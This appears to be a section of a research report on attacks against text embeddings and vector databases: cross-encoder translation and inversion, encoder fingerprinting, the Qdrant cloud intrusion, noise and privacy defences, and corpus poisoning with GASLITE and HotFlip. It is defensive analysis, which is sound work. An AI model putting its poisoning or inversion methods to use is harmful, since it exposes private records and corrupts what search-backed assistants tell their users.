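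### How good the translations are

Jha and colleagues trained translators on text from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries and Wikipedia answers. They then tested the translators on more text from that collection, on tweets and on hospital records. Three of the five main encoders are built on BERT and are labeled "related" in the table.

| Test texts | Candidates | Related encoders, no translation | Related encoders, translated | Unrelated encoders, translated |
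|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 8,192 | 99–100% | 99–100% | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 89–100% | 91–100% | 53–100% |
| Hospital records | 8,192 | 59–100% | 46–100% | 1–60% |

The figures are top-1 accuracies across all pairs. Related encoders were already so alike that translation hardly helped, and on hospital records it usually lowered accuracy. Translation helped most with unrelated encoders, shown in the last column, which scored 0% without it. For these pairs, vec2vec matched most vectors correctly on familiar text, but on hospital records it matched only 1% between the encoders GTR and E5, in either direction. In one direction, the translated vectors still had an average similarity of 0.82 to the correct ones, but medical records resemble one another, and on average more than a thousand others were closer.

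The hospital test also differs from the attack it is meant to represent. The translators were trained on a million Natural Questions vectors made by the "unknown" encoder, whereas someone who steals a clinic's database would have only the clinic's vectors to train on. Training on those might work better or worse, but the experiment did not test this.

An attacker also needs many vectors from the unknown encoder. For one pair of encoders, Jha and colleagues kept a million vectors from the known encoder, which an attacker can make at will, and reduced the number from the unknown one. Accuracy was 92% with a million, 81% with 50,000 and 1% with 10,000, so a recruitment agency with 10,000 vectors would have been safe from this version of the attack. They call the 50,000 result almost as good as the full one, which is fair for the average rank of the right answer (3.9 compared with 2.7) but less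 so for accuracy.

Training is also unreliable. Jha and colleagues trained a translator 15 times for a pair of unrelated encoders, and only three runs reached 80% accuracy. Their main results come from the best of several runs, and they could identify the best run because they had the correct answers.

### Replications and a simpler method

*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) replaces the neural networks with little more than a rotation. The method sorts each of the two sets of vectors into 20 clusters. It matches clusters across the sets by comparing the similarities between clusters within each set, as one might match two unlabelled maps by the distances between towns. It describes every vector by its similarity to the matched clusters, uses these descriptions to form rough pairs, and fits a rotation to the pairs. It then repeatedly rotates the vectors, finds new nearest neighbours and fits the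 rotation again.

The process took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas vec2vec takes one to seven days on a graphics card. Accuracy was 96 to 100% for all 20 combinations of the same five encoders. Each side had only about 26,000 vectors, so 50,000 is no longer a safe lower limit. One pair of encoders needed 30 clusters because the method often settled on a poorer answer with 20.

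A later replication, *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026), got worse results for vec2vec. It reran both methods on ten combinations of encoders and measured the share of wrong candidates that lie closer than the right one, where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Vec2vec stayed at or near chance on five combinations and reached 0.14 at best, while mini-vec2vec scored 0.0000 on eight. These figures average several runs, including the failed ones that Jha and colleagues' selection left out. Mini-vec2vec still varied a good deal between runs on one combination, and the paper points out that an attacker without pairs has no way to pick the good run.

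The central claim of vec2vec, that vectors can be aligned without pairs, has therefore held up better than the vec2vec method. But Dar took the sentences for both sets of vectors from Natural Questions. An attacker would have to guess the subject of the stolen texts and find similar texts, and Dar didn't test how close the guess must be. Dar also didn't try to extract text or facts from the aligned vectors.

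### From translated vectors to facts

An attacker can infer attributes of a text from its stolen vector without a decoder to reconstruct the text. As in ordinary text classification, the attacker compares the vector with those of candidate labels and picks the closest. Jha and colleagues tested this on hospital records, using 2,673 disease descriptions as labels, and counted a success if at least one of the ten closest labels applied to the patient. When the attacker knew the encoder, the success rate was 76 to 100%. A breach of vectors from a known encoder can therefore expose patients' diagnoses.

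With an unknown and unrelated encoder, the rate after translation fell to 9 to 36%, compared with 3 to 20% without translation, so vec2vec helped, but not with every pair of encoders. The test is also lenient, since the attacker doesn't know which of the ten labels is right. On tweets with 19 possible topics, the closest label was correct 24 to 38% of the time, about as often as when the attacker knew the encoder. The labelling method therefore limited accuracy on the tweets much more than translation did.

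Jha and colleagues also tried to turn translated vectors back into text, using an existing inversion method that doesn't have to be trained for each encoder. They tested this on 50 emails from the energy company Enron. With the pair of encoders for which this worked best, the output revealed information about 80% of the emails.

"Revealed information" is a much lower standard than recovering the text. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, answered yes or no to whether each reconstruction leaked "any information about the original email". From an email saying that an expense report was ready for approval, the attack produced a fragment about an "upcoming expense statement" with a garbled date, which gives away the topic but no amount or name. A guess that a company email concerns a business matter might also get a yes. Giving the judge reconstructions paired with the wrong emails would measure how often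 this happens, but Jha and colleagues report no such check. With 50 emails, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. The attack also did worse on other pairs of encoders.

### Is this document in the database?

An attacker who already has a text may only want to know whether a database contains it. For example, an employer might check whether a recruitment agency holds an employee's CV. This is called membership inference, and it is easy with stolen vectors and a known encoder. Liu and colleagues note in their work on page images that encoding a known document again reproduces its stored vectors, so the attacker only has to look for a match. If the attacker split the document differently from the database, the vectors would not match exactly, but close matches would probably remain.

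The question is harder to answer with an unknown encoder than the matching scores suggest. In those tests, the right vector was always among the candidates, so the translator only had to rank it first. An employer must also be able to tell when the CV isn't there. Translated vectors typically have a similarity of 0.7 to 0.9 to the true vector, and another nurse's CV might be just as close.

Membership inference can also mean testing whether an encoder was trained on a particular text. A match in a database can't show this, because an encoder produces a vector for any text, including text it wasn't trained on.

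### Finding out which encoder it is

Keeping the encoder's name secret gives limited protection. Liu and colleagues identified encoders from stored vectors alone. They ruled out encoders whose vectors differed in length or number from the stolen ones, then encoded 2,000 public pages with each remaining encoder and chose the one whose vectors came closest to the stolen ones. With 13 public encoders, they were right in all 26,000 tests, each using the vectors of a single page. The attack can't identify a private encoder, because the attacker has no copy to compare.

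Raelijohn and colleagues' own attack doesn't even need vectors. The attacker types queries into a search system and sees which documents come back, without their order or scores. Two assumptions make this work: the collection is public, and the encoder is on a known list. The attacker can then build a copy of the search system with each encoder on the list and compare the results, using the Jaccard index:

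J = (documents in both sets) / (documents in either set)

If the real system and a copy each return three documents and share two, J is 2/4, or 0.5. Any value below 1 eliminates that candidate.

Raelijohn and colleagues tested 13 open encoders on about 7,400 passages from a Microsoft search collection. When the system returned three documents, 1,249 of 7,433 generated questions could each distinguish all 13 encoders. When it returned five, 4,547 could. Odd queries worked even better, with all 11 strings of random letters and all 11 instructions such as "Short answer only" succeeding. In a test with a chatbot, the language model generally refused to answer the random strings, but the system still displayed the passages it had retrieved.

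The number of successful questions rose to 1,860 when the real system had a reranker and the copies didn't, but this doesn't necessarily help the attacker. A reranker can change which documents come back even when the encoder is the same, so the strict rule might also eliminate the right candidate. The experiment couldn't detect this because it compared each system only with the 12 wrong encoders. The same problem could arise if the copies split the documents differently from the real system. Operators can make the attack harder by returning nothing below a minimum similarity. A minimum of 0.5 defeated every odd query but left 580 of the generated questions working. With one encoder, it also cut the share of relevant passages found from 54% to 15%.

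### Pages with many vectors

Liu and colleagues' attack reconstructs pages that are stored as about a thousand vectors each. The attacker needs only those vectors and a public encoder. The researchers trained an image generator on about 683,000 public pages and their vectors, then used it to redraw unseen pages. The attack recovered 47% of the words. Part of that reflects vocabulary shared between pages, since returning the most similar training page recovered 23%. For sensitive tokens, the most similar page recovered only 15%, a third of what the attack recovered, so much of the sensitive content came from the vectors. In a section of one statistical table, which the researchers chose as an illustration, the redrawn page had 59 of 60 numbers right. It showed the other as −53 instead of 58, and nothing on the page marked the error.

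A redrawn page can also identify its original, even when most of its text is unreadable. When Liu and colleagues used the redrawn pages as search queries, the original ranked first among 19,252 pages 98.4% of the time. With a second encoder, the original ranked first 70.2% of the time, although the attack recovered only 8% of the words, fewer than they would have recovered by returning the most similar training page.

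Storing a page's vectors in random order leaves search results unchanged, and it cut the share of pages for which the attack ranked the source first to 3.8%. But each vector retains traces of its position. Using a model trained to restore the order, the attack brought that share back up to 93.5% and recovered 23% of the words. On the second encoder, restoring the order raised the share only from 0.6% to 11.2%. Merging similar vectors was a better defense. When merging reduced the number of vectors per page to a third, the attack recovered 8% of the words and ranked the source first for about 1% of pages, while search quality fell by less than 1%. Liu and colleagues didn't try to recover the positions of merged vectors, so a stronger attack may do better.

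## What happens when a vector database is breached, and what protects the vectors?

The attacks described so far begin with stolen vectors. In late November 2026, intruders gained administrative access to part of the cloud service of Qdrant, a German company that makes a popular vector database. They also obtained credentials for the systems that run its customers' databases. As of December 6, nobody had established that they copied any customer's vectors. A thief who gets into a vector database may not need embedding inversion, because many databases store the original text beside the vector. Operators can control access and store the text elsewhere without reducing search quality. Defences that alter the vectors reduce accuracy, and some of them fail against attackers who adapt.

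### The Qdrant intrusion

The fullest account comes from Antipov (2026), in *Qdrant взломана. Хакеры захватили административный доступ к облаку*, a Russian security news report on a notice that Qdrant sent to customers. The intruders used stolen credentials that Qdrant had set up to automate its own internal operations. The company has not explained how they got them. With these credentials they gained administrative privileges in part of the system that manages the cloud service. They then obtained further credentials, which opened the systems where customers' clusters run. (A cluster is the set of machines that holds a customer's database.)

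Qdrant's security staff noticed suspicious activity on December 3, days after the intruders first gained access. From 15:10 to 15:55 UTC that day, a change to database credentials disrupted the web console, the cloud API and some software downloads. Antipov attributes the disruption to the intruders. Qdrant then revoked the compromised access, replaced credentials, tightened network restrictions and expanded its logging.

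On December 6 Qdrant announced urgent security maintenance. In *Security maintenance* (2026), a notice for a South-East Asian region of Microsoft's Azure cloud, the company said it would replace the machines under every cluster, taking each offline for about half an hour. It warned customers in a German region to expect up to an hour offline. The monitoring site outages.live's *Qdrant Cloud outage, Dec 6 2026 (ongoing)* (2026) lists similar notices for five Azure regions in all. The timing suggests a response to the intrusion, but Qdrant didn't state a connection in these notices.

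The number of affected customers is unknown. The intruders held credentials that let them read the directory of cloud users, and Qdrant did not log such reads, so it can't rule out that they copied names and email addresses. Customers can check the audit logs for their clusters, which record who made each request, when, on which collection and whether the system allowed it. But someone with control of the underlying machine could copy the database's files without sending it a request, so a log with no suspicious requests would be weak evidence that the vectors are safe.

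The keys to a database can also leak from another system. Cornelißen (2026), in *Northflank*, describes an October 30 intrusion at Northflank, a platform where developers run their software. The company told customers to assume that intruders had decrypted all their environment variables, the settings in which applications commonly keep passwords and keys. The security firm Wiz counted at least nine platforms in a run of attacks that month. Nobody has reported a link to the Qdrant intrusion, but a breach like Northflank's would expose an application's database key along with its other secrets.

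### Who can open the database

Access control limits what a thief can do with a stolen key. According to Qdrant's *Secure Every Deployment*, a new key lets its holder manage and write to a whole cluster by default. Customers can instead issue read-only keys, restrict a key to chosen collections and set an expiry date. The recruitment agency's search page only needs to read one collection of CVs. If it uses a default key, anyone who steals that key can read everything in the cluster and add or change vectors. After the intrusion, Qdrant advised customers to replace their keys and look for unexpected changes.

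Access limits work only if the software enforces them correctly. *CVE-2026-25628*, an entry published in February 2026 by Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), describes a flaw in Qdrant's database that let a user with read-only access append data to arbitrary files. Version 1.16.0 fixed it. Qdrant's *Security & Access Control* warns that free installations run on a company's own machines are not secure by default, and that operators must turn on keys, encrypted connections and audit logs themselves.

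Qdrant runs each cluster in its own restricted container, with network rules meant to stop one customer from reaching another's data. The November intruders bypassed this barrier by coming through the systems that Qdrant uses to manage all the clusters. Customers can reduce that exposure by keeping the database on their own infrastructure, an arrangement Qdrant calls Hybrid Cloud. Qdrant says it has no access to data stored this way, but customers still rely on the company for management and software. The December 3 disruption also stopped Hybrid Cloud customers from downloading software images, and Qdrant had not said how far the intrusion affected each type of deployment.

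### Encryption and the original text

Qdrant encrypts its storage volumes, and customers on its Premium tier can supply their own keys. Encryption at rest protects the vectors on a stolen disk or backup without affecting search results. It does much less against someone who controls the running system, because the database has to decrypt vectors to compare them. A customer who holds the key can withdraw it to cut off later access, but the vectors are readable as long as the database is working.

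Cryptographers can also compute on data that stays encrypted. Homomorphic encryption lets a server add and multiply encrypted numbers, while secure multiparty computation splits the work among several servers so that none of them learns the data. A similarity score is a sum of products, so either method can in principle return the same ranking as ordinary search, but both add computing time and network traffic. *DeepInvert* (Huang, Hong and Wei, 2026) and *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2026), two papers on protecting prompts sent to cloud models, describe this overhead as substantial or prohibitive. Both refer to running a whole language model on encrypted data, which takes far more computation than comparing two vectors, so their assessments don't establish whether encrypted search is practical.

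A cheaper idea is to rotate every vector by the same secret matrix R. Rotation leaves all similarities unchanged:

(Rq) · (Rd) = q · d

Rotating every vector by the same secret matrix R leaves search results unchanged and prevents an ordinary inversion model from recovering the text. But Dar's mini-vec2vec can find an unknown rotation without any texts paired with their rotated vectors, if the attacker has other texts of the right kind. If the vectors have 768 entries and the attacker has 768 suitable texts with their rotated vectors, ordinary algebra gives R exactly.

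None of this matters if the text is in the same database, because a thief who copies the database can simply read it. Antipov notes that the contents may include internal documents and personal data. The operator can instead store only a document number with each vector and keep the passages in a separate system with its own credentials. The ranking doesn't change, but each search needs an extra lookup, as does any reranker that reads the text. This separation doesn't help if one stolen credential opens both systems. A thief may also still recover text from the vectors by inversion, which works best on the short chunks that many search systems use.

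### How much noise can search tolerate?

An operator can blur the vectors themselves by adding random noise before storing them. Suppose v is a vector of length 1 with d entries, and the operator adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to each entry. The noise n has a length of about s√d, and because its direction is random, it lies almost at a right angle to v. The original vector and the noise therefore form two sides of a right-angled triangle, which gives

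cos(v, v + n) ≈ 1 / √(1 + s²d)

With d = 768 and s = 0.01, s²d is 0.077 and the similarity is 0.96. At s = 0.05, the similarity falls to 0.59. This drop alone doesn't change the order of search results, because noise shrinks every document's score by about the same factor. Search gets worse because noise also raises or lowers each document's score by a random amount. For a clean query of length 1, that amount has standard deviation s, measured before the shrinking.

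| s | Similarity to the original | Chance of swapping two documents 0.02 apart | Gain of the luckiest of a million documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.00 | Almost none | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 8% | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.59 | 39% | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 44% | 0.49 |

Documents A and B from the first example, with scores of 0.8 and 0.6, would almost always keep their order at a noise level of s = 0.05. But real collections have many near ties, and the right document has to outscore every wrong one. In a collection of a million documents, that much noise raises some wrong document's score by about 0.24. A small archive on varied subjects can therefore tolerate more noise than a large archive of similar CVs.

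Morris and colleagues tested Gaussian noise as a defense against vec2text and found that s = 0.01 spoiled most reconstructions while barely reducing search quality. However, the noise hides less than this result suggests, as their attack had been trained on clean vectors. In their tests without noise, a passage with about a dozen wrong tokens typically had a similarity of 0.99 to the original. If noise of s = 0.01 is added to the original's vector, the result is still closer to the original's clean vector than to the faulty passage's, by about seven standard deviations. Even at s = 0.05, it would be closer to the original more than nine times in ten. An attacker would still have to find the right passage among a vast number of possible ones, some of which may match the noisy vector better by chance, but this calculation doesn't rule out an attack designed for noisy vectors.

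Huang and colleagues describe one way to remove noise. Gaussian noise spreads evenly over all the dimensions, while most of the variation among genuine vectors lies along a few directions. The attacker finds those directions by embedding public text and discards the rest. Keeping K of d directions leaves only K/d of the noise's energy. If 100 of 768 directions held nearly all the signal, this step would raise the similarity at s = 0.05 from 0.59 to about 0.89. A noise level chosen against a simple attack therefore offers less protection than it appears to. Noise can still be useful, because the operator could use the same method to repair search.

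### Differential privacy

Differential privacy turns the choice of noise into a guarantee. In its local form, which protects each text separately, a method M for producing vectors must satisfy, for any two texts x and x′ and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ

A small ε means an attacker who has the vector can't tell with much confidence which text produced it, whatever attack they use. The guarantee weakens quickly as ε grows. At ε = 1, a given vector can be up to 2.7 times as likely under one text as under another. At ε = 4 the factor is 55, and at ε = 15 it is about 3.3 million.

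Strong settings are very hard on embeddings. Two vectors of length 1 can be up to 2 apart, and the noise has to hide that whole distance. The textbook formula for Gaussian noise sets

s = 2 √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, s is about 9.7, roughly a thousand times the light noise above. With 768 dimensions, the noisy vector's similarity to the original is 0.004, and search would return almost random documents. Usable results require a large ε, at which the formal guarantee is too weak to show much about what a real attacker can recover.

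Huang and colleagues measured that directly by attacking systems in which a customer's device runs the first few layers of a language model, disguises the result and sends it to a cloud provider to run the rest. The provider receives a vector for every token, which reveals the token much more directly than one vector for a whole text does, so their recovery rates don't carry over to search embeddings.

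Their attack, DeepInvert, works as follows:

1. The attacker runs a copy of the defence on public text and trains a model to guess each token from its disguised vector. The real defence may use secret settings, so this model does well on the attacker's copy and often badly on real vectors.
2. The attacker takes the stolen vectors, whose text is unknown, and makes two versions of each sequence by hiding a few positions in one and many in the other.
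3. A slowly updated copy of the model guesses the tokens from the lightly masked version. The attacker trains the main model to make similar guesses from the heavily masked one.
4. Training alternates between the public text and the stolen vectors, moving from one to the other on a fixed schedule.

The second source of training material distinguishes DeepInvert from earlier attacks. Against a defence called ObfusLM, which secretly renumbers the vocabulary and mixes the vectors of similar tokens, DeepInvert recovered 73.5% of tokens, compared with 26.2% for the best earlier attack. Someone who steals a whole vector database has plenty of unlabelled vectors to learn from in this way, although nobody appears to have adapted the attack to search embeddings.

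The table shows some of the results. For film reviews, the task score is accuracy in judging whether a review is positive. For medical questions, it is a measure of word overlap with the reference answer.

| Defence | Model and task | Task score without → with defence | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentinelLMs (secret vocabulary and a geometric transformation) | RoBERTa, film reviews | 95.4 → 94.7 | 100% |
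| Santext, ε = 3 (replaces words with similar ones) | RoBERTa, film reviews | 95.4 → 84.6 | 84.4% |
| ObfusLM, ε = 0.1 | RoBERTa, film reviews | 95.4 → 86.4 | 73.5% |
| DPNR, ε = 15 (noise) | Llama 3 8B, medical questions | 80.4 → 72.5 | 95.3% |
| DPNR, ε = 15 (noise) | Qwen3.5 27B, medical questions | 96.0 → 4.3 | 33.1% |
| DP-Forward, ε = 15 (noise) | Llama 3 8B, medical questions | 80.4 → 2.3 | 8.4% |

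The two DPNR rows have the same ε but very different outcomes. DPNR limits the size of each coordinate separately and only loosely controls the size of the whole vector, so the same ε can add mild noise to one model's vectors and overwhelming noise to another's. DP-Forward limits the whole vector and resisted the attack, but its answers were useless. An operator who compares defences by ε alone could easily choose the wrong one.

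Noise worked better on easier tasks. Huang and colleagues found that some differentially private methods limited recovery of the text while keeping the vectors useful for judging whether a whole sentence is positive or negative. Such a broad label can stay accurate even when noise makes individual words unrecoverable. Ranking similar documents requires finer distinctions, so noise probably works less well for search.

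### Can a trained defence choose better noise?

Random noise damages useful and sensitive information alike. Tang, Jiang and Niu (2025), in *TextCrafter*, train a network to choose a perturbation for each vector. The network proposes a random change, removes the part that lies along a direction it has learned to protect, and scales what remains to a fixed length ε. (Here ε is a distance, and has nothing to do with differential privacy.) Training maximises the reward

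r = −α‖f′ − f‖ − βp(f′) − γ‖f′ − c‖

where f is the original vector, f′ the altered one, p(f′) a classifier's estimate that the text contains personal information, and c the centre of a group of similar vectors. The first term is meant to keep the change small. But the length of the change is always ε, so this term never varies and can't guide the training. In practice the network learns to make vectors look impersonal and to move them towards the centre of their group.

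Tang and colleagues tested the method against vec2text on four collections. The attack recovered 32 to 84% of texts exactly from unprotected vectors, and all three defences in the table below reduced this to almost zero. The table shows the accuracy of a classifier on the protected vectors, with macro-F1 in brackets. Macro-F1 gives rare classes as much weight as common ones, so a classifier that always picks the most common class scores badly.

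| Texts | No protection | Gaussian noise, s = 0.1 | Differential privacy, ε = 4 | TextCrafter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial news | 95.5 (93.5) | 65.0 (35.5) | 63.0 (27.3) | 76.0 (68.0) |
| Drug side effects | 98.0 (96.9) | 63.0 (46.8) | 62.0 (44.4) | 75.0 (50.9) |
| Film reviews | 98.5 (98.5) | 73.0 (73.0) | 52.5 (48.0) | 79.0 (68.0) |
| News topics | 86.0 (85.5) | 63.5 (49.7) | 59.5 (27.5) | 74.5 (65.1) |

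TextCrafter has the best accuracy on all four collections, though it still loses 11.5 to 23 points compared with unprotected vectors. Part of its lead over Gaussian noise may come from changing the vectors less. In 768 dimensions, noise of s = 0.1 has a length of about 2.8, while TextCrafter's change had a length of 2.5. On three of the four collections, the attacker's reconstructions were also slightly closer to the original under TextCrafter than under Gaussian noise. On film reviews, Gaussian noise had the higher macro-F1 despite its lower accuracy.

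Tang and colleagues didn't measure search performance, which their design may harm. Moving vectors towards the centre of their group may preserve the topic of a text while blurring the differences between texts on that topic. A classifier needs only the topic, but a recruiter looking for one nurse among several hundred needs those differences.

A determined attacker would also be stronger than the one in these tests. Tang and colleagues assume that the attacker has no access to the defence's network, and they report no test in which the attacker trains on protected vectors. An attacker who could submit texts to the agency's system and obtain the protected vectors could use those pairs to train an inversion model against the defence itself. The DeepInvert tests by Huang and colleagues don't show whether this would work, because their nine defences include neither TextCrafter nor Eguard, another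 trained defence.

### Averaging tokens together

Pooling combines several vectors into one, which discards detail rather than hiding it under noise. Yoon and colleagues use it to protect prompts sent to a cloud model. The user's device computes a vector for each token, averages each block of k neighbouring vectors, adds noise and sends the result. The cloud model, which the researchers trained on such vectors, answers without receiving the text.

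They varied k on questions about legal cases and measured how well an attacker could rebuild the prompt, using Rouge-L:

| Tokens per block (k) | Correct answers | Attacker's Rouge-L |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90.5% | 40.5 |
| 8 | 83.6% | 35.5 |
| 16 | 76.3% | 32.4 |

Larger blocks lowered accuracy by 14 points and the attacker's score by only 8. The legal prompts share a long standard opening that is easy to guess, so the scores overstate how much private content the attacker recovered. Yoon and colleagues counted the individual facts recovered from invented medical cases. With blocks of four, the attacker recovered 10% of symptoms, 1% of earlier conditions and fewer than 1% of ages. It got the patient's sex right 59% of the time, a little better than chance.

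On the same medical cases, the noise added for this protection cut correct answers from 92.8% to 59.2%. Yoon and colleagues' claim that the system keeps about 95% of its noise-free performance holds only for the legal questions. Their main attack was trained on clean vectors and tested on noisy ones, which again favours the defence, although they report the same trend with stronger attackers. Nobody has tried DeepInvert on this system either.

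For search, pooling helps most where a system stores many vectors per document. An ordinary encoder already averages a whole chunk into one vector, so pooling over blocks of 4 or 16 tokens would reveal more than a standard embedding does. Merging similar vectors, which Liu and colleagues tested on page images, works in much the same way. It sharply reduced what their attack recovered with almost no loss in search quality. This was a far better tradeoff than the noise and trained perturbations above achieved, though a stronger attack might narrow the gap.

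## How can planted documents change what a search returns?

An outsider who adds ten documents to a collection of millions can often get one of them into the top ten results for most questions on a chosen topic. This works if the documents' embeddings lie near those of the queries people will type, even if the documents don't answer the questions. Doing this for every subject at once takes far more documents, but it is easier for an intruder who can write vectors directly into the database.

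### The best place for a planted vector

In the earlier example, document C took first place by lying close to a single query. Most attackers want to reach many queries and don't know their exact wording. They therefore look for the passage with the highest average similarity to a sample of n queries:

maximise (1/n) Σ qᵢ · p = m · p, where m = (q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ) / n

Here qᵢ is the embedding of query i, p is the embedding of the planted passage, and m is the mean of the query embeddings. Both qᵢ and p have length 1. The product m · p equals the length of m times the cosine of the angle between m and p, so it is highest when p points the same way as m. The best p is therefore m / ‖m‖, which is m scaled to length 1, and its average similarity to the queries is ‖m‖.

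Suppose two query vectors lie at right angles, at (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Their mean is (0.5, 0.5, 0), and scaling it to length 1 gives the best planted vector, (0.71, 0.71, 0), which has a similarity of 0.71 to each query. A legitimate document at (0.65, 0.65, 0.39) covers both subjects and a third, and scores 0.65 on each query, so the planted passage outranks it on both. A specialist document that scores 0.8 on the first query would rank above the planted passage there, but the planted passage only has to outscore the tenth-ranked document to appear on a page of ten results.

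More queries make the attacker's job harder if they have little in common. When every pair of queries has the same similarity s, the best planted vector has this similarity to each of them:

‖m‖ = √( s + (1 − s)/n )

If the embeddings of ten queries are at right angles to one another, a single planted document can have a cosine similarity of at most 0.32 with all of them at once. With a hundred such queries the limit is 0.10, and the document would lose to almost any relevant one. If every pair of queries has a similarity of 0.6, as questions on one topic might, the limit is 0.80 for ten queries and still 0.78 for a hundred. Targeted poisoning, which aims at one question or topic, is therefore much easier than broad poisoning, which aims at whatever people may ask.

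An attacker targeting a broad range of queries can sort a sample of them into groups of similar queries and plant one passage for each group. Ben-Tov and Sharif proved in *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024) that finding the best grouping is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. But in their tests, an ordinary clustering method was usually good enough.

The attacker wants a place in the top k, and the average is only a proxy for that. The planted document has to outscore the document now in place k, and an outsider usually can't read the whole collection to find that score. Ben-Tov and Sharif write that fully maximising the average guarantees a place in the top results, which is true for a single query but not in general, as the hundred unrelated queries show. In their tests on single topics, though, the average and the share of queries captured rose together.

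### Finding a text that lands there

The formula gives a vector, but someone who can only publish a web page has to find a text that produces it. Embedding inversion poses the same problem, except that a poisoner has no original text to recover, so any text with a close enough embedding will work, even nonsense.

In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) searched for such texts with a method called HotFlip. It starts from an ordinary passage and repeatedly replaces one token, using the encoder's gradients to estimate which replacement would raise the average similarity most. The resulting passages were 50 tokens long and read unnaturally. The attack counted as successful on a query if at least one planted passage reached the top 20 results.

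Zhong and colleagues attacked Contriever, an open encoder trained without labelled pairs of questions and answers, with a single planted passage. The attack succeeded on 84% of unseen questions from Natural Questions and 75% of queries from MS MARCO, a Microsoft collection of 8.8 million web passages with real search queries. Against the other four single-vector encoders, one passage succeeded on at most 2.4% of queries, and 50 passages succeeded on 12 to 81%. With 500 passages, the attack succeeded against every encoder on at least half of the Natural Questions test.

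Contriever is a poor guide to systems that use cosine similarity, because it ranks by the plain product q · d without dividing by the lengths of the vectors. An attacker can therefore gain by making the planted vector longer, an advantage that cosine similarity removes. In the example with two queries, a planted vector of length 2 would score 1.41 on both, more than any document of length 1 could. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that planted passages had unusually long vectors on encoders that, like Contriever, don't divide by length.

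*Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) notes that Zhong and colleagues gave the attacker a complete set of training queries. An outsider wouldn't normally have one for the target system, but may not need it, because fifty passages optimised for Contriever on Natural Questions also succeeded on 94% of queries in a collection of financial questions.

Changing the type of search made more difference. Planted passages never reached the top 20 results of BM25, a standard keyword search method, even when Zhong and colleagues optimised them for it. ColBERT, which stores a vector for each token, was only partly resistant, since 50 longer passages succeeded on 20% of queries.

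### One question, one topic or every topic

Ben-Tov and Sharif's attack, GASLITE, has the same objective but searches for the text more effectively. It keeps the attacker's message fixed at the start of the passage and optimises only the 100 tokens after it. It also checks that the encoder will split the finished text into the intended tokens. The 2023 attack did not check this, and on some encoders it did worse than repeating the query in the passage.

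They tested GASLITE on nine encoders with the MS MARCO collection, in which ten planted passages make up about one in 880,000.

| Target | Passages planted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One known question | 1 | First place every time, on all nine encoders |
| Unseen questions on one topic | 10 | In the top ten for more than half of questions, on six of nine encoders |
| Unseen questions on any subject | 100 | In the top ten for 5 to 20% of questions, on most encoders |

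The message on its own never reached the top ten for a known question, so the added text was responsible for every top-ten result there. For the second row, the attacker had half of the queries about each of eight topics, and the test used the other half. This is probably the most realistic case, because someone who wants to smear a public figure knows what the searches will be about, but not how people will phrase them, and can have a language model write sample questions.

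Ben-Tov and Sharif also calculated how successful an attacker would be if they could insert the ideal vectors directly, without finding texts to match them. GASLITE achieved most of that success on every encoder, so a better method of finding texts would add little, at least for single topics. To capture many more queries, an attacker would mainly need more passages.

### Attackers who can only query the encoder

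GASLITE needs the encoder's weights to calculate gradients. Many systems run open models, so an attacker can download the weights. The most downloaded model on Hugging Face, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, belongs to the MiniLM family that Ben-Tov and Sharif attacked.

OpenAI keeps its weights private, but an attacker who can send texts to its encoder can still try random changes to a passage and keep those that raise its similarity to the target questions. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *TROPT*, adapted a random search method of this kind that other researchers had built to break chatbots' safety training. They used it on OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which they could only query, and used GASLITE on the open encoder E5. They planted ten passages in MS MARCO, aimed at questions about Harry Potter. On both encoders, at least one passage reached the top ten for 72 to 76% of unseen questions.

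They describe this as a small proof of concept. The test had 62 questions, all on one topic, so the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way, and the gap between 72% and 76% is two or three questions. Still, keeping the weights secret evidently doesn't prevent targeted poisoning.

The attacker has to know which encoder the system uses. Zhong and colleagues found that passages made for one encoder succeeded on a similar one less than 0.5% of the time and never on one from a different family, so the same attack text sent to every search engine would fail on most of them. The methods described earlier would help an attacker identify the encoder from its vectors or search results.

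### Retrievers built from text generators

Most of the encoders in these studies are small models from before 2024. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) tested an improved version of HotFlip against six newer encoders built from text generators and, for comparison, two older designs, Contriever and BGE-M3. The attacker had the encoders' weights and planted 50 passages aimed at questions on all subjects. The table gives the percentage of unseen queries for which at least one planted passage reached the top 20.

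| Encoder | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever (older design) | 94.8 | 89.3 | 99.5 |
| BGE-M3 (older design) | 21.2 | 6.1 | 55.0 |
| Linq | 14.8 | 0.7 | 43.8 |
| DIVER | 20.7 | 8.4 | 13.5 |
| ReasonEmbed | 11.9 | 10.1 | 24.1 |
| Qwen3 (8 billion parameters) | 5.2 | 0.3 | 11.0 |
| ReasonIR | 3.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| GTE (7 billion parameters) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The newer encoders were generally less vulnerable, though Linq still had an attack success rate of 43.8% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require two documents. Larger encoders may also be less vulnerable, since the smallest Qwen3 encoder had a rate of 25.1% on the same questions, more than twice that of the largest. Passages made for one of the eight encoders again almost never worked on another, with a success rate below 1% for every pair.

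These rates measure how well one method did, and a better method could succeed much more often. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues had a 34.9% success rate on MS MARCO with 50 passages, against a version of Contriever trained on that collection. Li and colleagues reached 89.3% with the same number and length of passages, apparently against the same model. Different test queries may explain part of the increase, but most of it probably comes from better optimisation.

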